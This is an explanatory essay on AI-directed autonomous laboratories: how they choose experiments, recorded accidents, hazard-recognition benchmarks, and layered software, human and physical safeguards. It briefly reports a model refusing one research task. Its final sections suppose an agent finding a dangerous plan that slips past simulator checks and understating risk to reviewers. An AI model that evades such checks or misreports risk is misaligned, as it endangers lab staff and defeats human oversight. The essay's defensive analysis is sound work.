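In 2023, Nature published a paper reporting that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials by itself within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later received a correction. Part of the difficulty is that the paper calls its targets new to the laboratory, meaning they were absent from the data used to train its recipe-writing algorithms. Chemists may already know a material that counts as new in this sense.

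A later A-Lab dataset, *The Precursor Genome*, gives an idea of how much checking such work requires. The laboratory reacted every possible pair of 46 starting powders, for a total of 1,035 reactions. At the 2023 rate, the robots could process that many samples in five to ten days. Software analysed 1,351 X-ray scans and produced 1,950 interpretations, which human experts then validated. If each interpretation took 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take one expert about 490 hours, or 12 working weeks.

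Skipping such checks is risky when each experiment depends on earlier ones. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, reports that an agent made a small error while investigating whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts, then carried on from it. Such errors can affect which tools an agent uses next, what evidence it relies on and what it decides.

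Even rare errors add up over a long series of steps. On a computer, somebody can correct the faulty step and rerun the rest, but in a laboratory that processes 150 samples a day, a mistake that goes unnoticed for a week could spoil 1,050 samples.

### Choosing experiments well

The A-Lab could test every pair of its 46 powders, but there are 15,180 possible combinations of three and 163,185 of four. At 150 samples a day, testing every combination of three would take more than three months, and testing every combination of four would take about three years, even with only one recipe for each. Choosing experiments well can therefore save far more time than running them slightly faster.

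*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The tested model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two of whom attempted each task with the same resources, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

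Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result, Opus 5.5 would need about 17, or between 9 and 35 across the interval. It refused one of the eight tasks, but the figure is almost the same for the other seven. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

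An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Very little of that difference came from choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn priced computing at $2.50 an hour, so finishing in 17 hours instead of 40 saves only about $57. Most of the rest must come from wages, since they priced the experts' time at $119 an hour. If experimental time cost $1,000 an hour, the same reduction in hours would save about $22,600.

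Models can also avoid some trials by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the earlier scores from the same runs, then asked them to forecast the next score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. An exact information reward would be close to zero for experiments whose results a model can already forecast accurately.

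It is uncertain whether these savings would carry over to slow physical trials. The TasteVal tasks give clear feedback, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks, a drop that size could be due to chance. Materials researchers often face a harder version of this problem because they may disagree about what they have made.

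Noise may be a bigger obstacle. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. In a laboratory where copies of the same mixture typically differ by 17%, a model that rarely repeats experiments could spend many trials pursuing improvements that were due to chance.

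The pace of the work also differs. In TasteVal, a model runs one experiment at a time and learns from it before designing the next. It can also cancel an unpromising run and save the remaining computing time. Ginkgo's robots tested thousands of mixtures in each round, but GPT-5 had only six rounds in six months to learn from the results. Choosing better experiments doesn't shorten a 20-hour reaction, and stopping the reaction early doesn't recover the ingredients.

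Savings in money may carry over better than savings in time. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. A laboratory that runs fewer trials uses less of both. Suppose a project costs $100,000, of which $70,000 depends on the number of trials. Getting the same result with 2.3 times fewer trials would save about $40,000. If only $30,000 depended on the number of trials, because most of the budget went on equipment and people checking the results, the saving would be about $17,000.

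## Physical hazards and safeguards in automated laboratories

Each of GPT-5's design errors at Ginkgo wasted one plate. A similar error in a laboratory that heats flammable liquids could start a fire. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) warns of accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures as automated laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) worries that such systems will connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

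The main risks in chemistry are toxic emissions, fires and explosions, according to *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*. Automated laboratories typically handle small quantities, which limits the scale of most accidents. Small quantities give less protection in biology, because an escaped organism can multiply.

Robots add hazards of their own. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Chemist Eye*, point out that a mobile robot can collide with people and its lithium battery can make a fire worse. Ordinary fire alarms don't control the robots, so a robot might keep working during a fire or drive into it. According to *PREVENT* (2025), the laser scanners and force sensors on mobile robots don't detect a spill, a stray vial or a contaminated glove on the floor, and a robot that drops a vial may carry on without it.

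### An unattended reaction

The University of Delaware's *Incident Involving Unattended Reaction* describes a fire that involved no robots. A researcher left a reaction running in a fume hood, a ventilated enclosure for hazardous work. The reaction exploded overnight and ignited other material in the hood, including a solvent that fuelled an extremely hot fire. Three sprinkler heads ran for about two and a half hours, and the water caused further damage.

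The researcher had reportedly run the same reaction in the same apparatus before, but the university later determined that the reaction needed a high-pressure reactor. The earlier successes were weak evidence that the next attempt would be safe, as with the wall that dries out a little more in each trial.

Somebody in the room might have noticed a warning sign, moved the solvent or had the water shut off sooner, but they might also have been hurt by the explosion. Automated laboratories often run overnight with nobody present. This protects people, but it means the equipment must detect problems and respond to them automatically.

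The university now requires prior approval for unattended reactions, recommends a dry run of new procedures without the hazardous materials, and tells researchers to store chemicals outside the hood. Designers of automated laboratories are building approvals and dry runs into their software.

### Accidents without a rate

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, reports that in existing laboratories, reactions have overheated under conditions an AI recommended, robots have collided with objects missing from their maps, and misidentified materials have led to incompatible mixtures. It also reports that in biology, departures from the planned procedure have compromised containment. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues report in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* that a glass door on a dosing machine broke because a programmer forgot to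 include the command to open it.

Neither account gives the number of accidents or experiments, so readers can't calculate an accident rate from them. *Safe-SDL* proposes that laboratories record incidents per hour of operation, sorted by severity.

It also proposes giving a system more autonomy once it has operated without incidents, typically for hundreds of successful operations. This is a modest test, because after 300 operations without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a laboratory that processes 150 samples a day would have an incident on most days. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 operations without an incident, or 200 days in the same laboratory. Even then, the record would apply only to similar experiments, and a system rewarded for information would tend to choose unfamiliar ones.

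### Can models recognise the hazards?

Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, tested whether AI models can spot laboratory hazards and plan around them. They photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink with a robot's cameras, and wrote 164 tasks based on US workplace safety rules. Some tasks were harmless, while in others the right response was to stop and warn somebody, or to refuse.

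The researchers tested 33 models in March 2026 and gave the same tasks to people with relevant training. The models answered multiple-choice questions, then had to list the hazards in each scene and write a plan. The table compares the people with two of the strongest models, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
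| Agreement with experts' lists of unsafe factors | 87.8 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
| Plans that matched the experts' plans | 85.4 | 50.0 | 42.1 |
| Correct risk level on the more dangerous tasks | 94.5 | 67.1 | 77.1 |
| Overall safety score | 87.3 | 53.7 | 52.6 |

The second row shows the number of factors on both lists divided by the number on either list. GPT-5.2 scored badly on this measure mainly because of false alarms. It found 70% of the experts' factors, but more than half of the factors it listed were not on the experts' list. It also underestimated the danger in about a third of the more dangerous tasks. The models tended to overlook transparent glassware, which is a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory. Newer models may do better.

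These scores don't measure how often accidents would happen, because the researchers chose the tasks to cover every level of risk, whereas a laboratory may face serious danger often or hardly ever. Suppose a model underestimates the risk in 23% of dangerous tasks, as Gemini 3 Pro did, in a laboratory that runs 150 experiments a day. If one experiment in 1,000 is dangerous and other safeguards catch 90% of the model's mistakes, about one mistake gets through every 290 days. With the same benchmark score, more than three get through every day if one experiment in ten is dangerous and nothing else catches the mistakes. An information reward could move a laboratory from the first case towards the second by changing which experiments the agent proposes.

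### Following one experiment through the safeguards

Suppose an agent proposes adding all of the catalyst at once to make a reaction finish quickly. The reactor must stay below 100°C.

*Safe-SDL* recommends writing such limits as rules that software can check. Here the rule could be h = 100 − T, where T is the temperature, and the reactor is safe as long as h is zero or more. A filter called a control barrier function then checks every command against the condition

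$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h$$

where the designer chooses γ. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by 4°C per minute at 60°C, by 1°C per minute at 90°C, and not at all at 100°C. If the agent asks for 5°C per minute at 60°C, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule and allows 4°C.

The filter works only if the equipment can carry out its commands. Suppose the catalyst makes the reaction heat up by 15°C per minute, but the cooling system can offset only 10°C per minute. The temperature will rise by 5°C per minute whatever the filter does, and no robot can remove the catalyst. The laboratory has to identify this problem before adding the catalyst.

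Under the framework, software therefore simulates the whole operation first, including intermediate temperatures. *Safe-SDL* describes such a case, where a simulation predicted a spike to 300°C. The software rejected the plan, and the agent instead proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The case illustrates how the checks should work but doesn't measure how often they miss a dangerous plan. The framework is based mainly on an analysis of other groups' systems.

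*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system that Google researchers built and tested on a real liquid-handling robot. VERID keeps a virtual copy of the equipment and its contents, and every set of commands must run successfully on the copy before the robot can carry it out. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent then mixed the liquid with seven tips.

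The simulator did not predict everything that happened to the liquid. In another test, dye settled at the bottom of the wells, so each transfer carried forward about 70% of it instead of 50%. The agent attributed this to poor mixing, but an operator had to watch the video to find the full cause. VERID mainly tracks volumes, positions and time. It also has rules against hazardous mixtures, but the tests used only food colouring and water, so they don't show whether it would catch an overheating reaction.

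**Reviewed drivers.** A driver is the software that turns a command into movements of a machine. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent choose from a list of commands that engineers have reviewed, but not rewrite the drivers during an experiment. The system also checks that each value is within its permitted range. This would stop the agent from bypassing a pump's limits, but it might not stop a dangerous plan. If the limit is 5 ml per command, four permitted commands in a row still add 20 ml, unless the driver also limits the total.

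Several laboratories use PUDA on real equipment. Ren and colleagues don't report testing how many dangerous commands it stops, and they don't claim that every command it permits is safe.

RABIT, developed at the University of British Columbia, checks each command against rules such as "a robot arm cannot enter a device whose door is closed". Wattoo and colleagues tested it in stages, first in a simulator, then on cheap robot arms surrounded by toys and cardboard models, and finally in a working chemistry laboratory.

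On the cheap arms, a colleague introduced 16 programming errors that could have caused damage. RABIT caught eight. After the researchers changed it in response to the misses, it caught 12, and the simulator caught one more. The first result is a better guide to how RABIT would handle new errors, because the researchers had not yet adjusted it to the ones it missed. Even if the 16 errors were a random sample, catching eight would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The researchers warn against treating their figures as the rate to expect in practice.

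The final version caught all six errors that could have broken expensive equipment and raised no false alarms. It missed errors that left the robot working without a vial, because the gripper had no sensor to detect one. It also did not account for people nearby. Another laboratory that the researchers visited had abandoned its safety sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions.

Somebody also has to enter the rules correctly. In the chemistry laboratory, one researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and RABIT's developers spent another four correcting the description. One location had a minus sign where it needed a plus. After these corrections, RABIT caught every unsafe action the researcher tried.

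When RABIT finds a problem, it stops the experiment. Wattoo and colleagues note that stopping can itself be dangerous, for example if it leaves a robot arm holding a volatile substance where somebody could bump into it. Stopping a reactor partway through a reaction could be worse if it also stopped the cooling.

A monitoring system may detect a reaction that overheats despite other safeguards. Chemist Eye, from the University of Liverpool, uses infrared cameras to watch chosen places for heat, and ordinary cameras to look for people who have collapsed or aren't wearing lab coats. An AI model that interprets images helps decide where the robots should go, and the system alerts staff. It identified 88% of possible hazards and made the right decision 95% of the time. A 2025 preprint by Munguia-Galeano and colleagues had reported 97% for identifying hazards.

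The researchers used recordings from a laboratory with three mobile robots but tested the system's responses in simulation, so the results don't show how well it would control robots during a real fire. The system also reacts only after something has gone wrong. It could keep a robot's battery away from a burning reactor but couldn't stop the reaction.

A person may be able to reject a plan before it is carried out. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* describes planning software that requests approval at set points. In VERID's supervised runs, the operator's approval applied only to the exact script that the simulator had checked, so the agent could not change it afterwards.

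Reviewing 150 experiments a day for safety, at five minutes each, would take 12.5 hours. Reviewing them in batches is quicker but makes a single dangerous experiment easier to miss. A laboratory could measure this problem by hiding dangerous plans among harmless ones and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as RABIT's developers did with programming errors.

### When several safeguards share a mistake

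*Safe-SDL* argues that a mistake would have to get past several independent layers before it hurt anyone. If three layers each miss one dangerous plan in ten, and their failures are independent, one dangerous plan in 1,000 gets through. But if all three rely on the same incorrect bottle label, they may all approve the same dangerous plan.

In one real case, an AI-directed synthesis made an unwanted by-product along with the intended substance. The two had the same mass, so the instrument used to identify the product could not distinguish them, and the system went on to the next steps. This produced a useless mixture but injured no one. In a more dangerous synthesis, the simulation, the checks against written rules and the human review could all have been based on the same false record. To fix the problem, the laboratory added a second instrument that works on a different principle.

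### The Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026, Anthropic began sharing an early version of its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Each device's driver produces a file that shows the agent what the device can measure, what it can change and which safety limits apply. A manufacturer could, for instance, restrict the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy robot arm, as The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* reports.

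This could prevent accidents that happen because an agent doesn't know what a machine can safely do. Much of that knowledge is recorded only in paper manuals or known only to experienced staff. Users can enter it themselves or answer questions from an agent, which then helps write the description. Somebody still has to check the result, as the misplaced minus sign in RABIT shows.

Enforced limits are even more important because agents can use programs they write to control several devices without considering each step. This is useful for fast or long tasks, but the agent may not be monitoring the devices when conditions change.

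When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to help Claude recognise that the errors had a physical cause and were not software bugs. Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. The company is using the preview to develop more safety evaluations with its partners, and plans to publish its findings when it releases the standard openly.

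### When the best experiment is close to the limit

VERID's agent already learns from the difference between its predictions and the results, although it stores the lessons as written notes. Ren and colleagues suggest that records from PUDA could one day be used to train models through reinforcement learning. If such training rewarded gaining information, the agent would favour experiments whose results the simulator predicts badly.

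Suppose the reactor's limit is 100°C and the thermometer has a typical error of 1°C. The agent can choose between a familiar reaction and an unfamiliar one, both with a predicted peak of 95°C. The ± figures are standard deviations:

| Reaction | Predicted peak | Information gained | Chance of exceeding 100°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95 ± 2°C | 1.2 bits | 0.6% |
| Unfamiliar | 95 ± 10°C | 3.3 bits | 31% |

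Both would pass a check based only on the simulator's predicted peak, and the information reward is higher for the unfamiliar one. A rule that allows at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit would reject it. With the same uncertainty, its predicted peak would have to fall to about 77°C to pass. Like the safe-set algorithms, this rule protects the reactor only if the simulator's error bars are accurate.

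An agent can rehearse many versions of a plan in a simulator without using any materials, but each dangerous version it tries is another chance for the simulator to wrongly classify one as safe. Suppose the simulator makes this error for 1% of dangerous plans. If an agent tries 100 different dangerous plans and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. An agent looking only for informative experiments could find such a plan without intending to deceive anyone. The laboratory could reduce this risk by checking the chosen plan with a second simulator that the agent has never used.

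Reviewed drivers would still stop the agent from rewriting the pump controls during an experiment, but the agent could look for informative combinations of permitted commands. Human reviewers should see the simulator's predictions and error bars directly, as well as the agent's description of the risk, because the agent could gain by understating the risk.

Physical limits are the safeguards that depend least on the agent's goals or on anyone's predictions. *Safe-SDL* describes pressure-relief valves and rupture disks that work even when the control system has failed, and processes that limit how much energy an accident can release. If the robot can reach only enough catalyst for a small reaction, no sequence of commands can produce a large one. Keeping spare solvent out of the fume hood, as the University of Delaware now requires, also limits the size of a fire.
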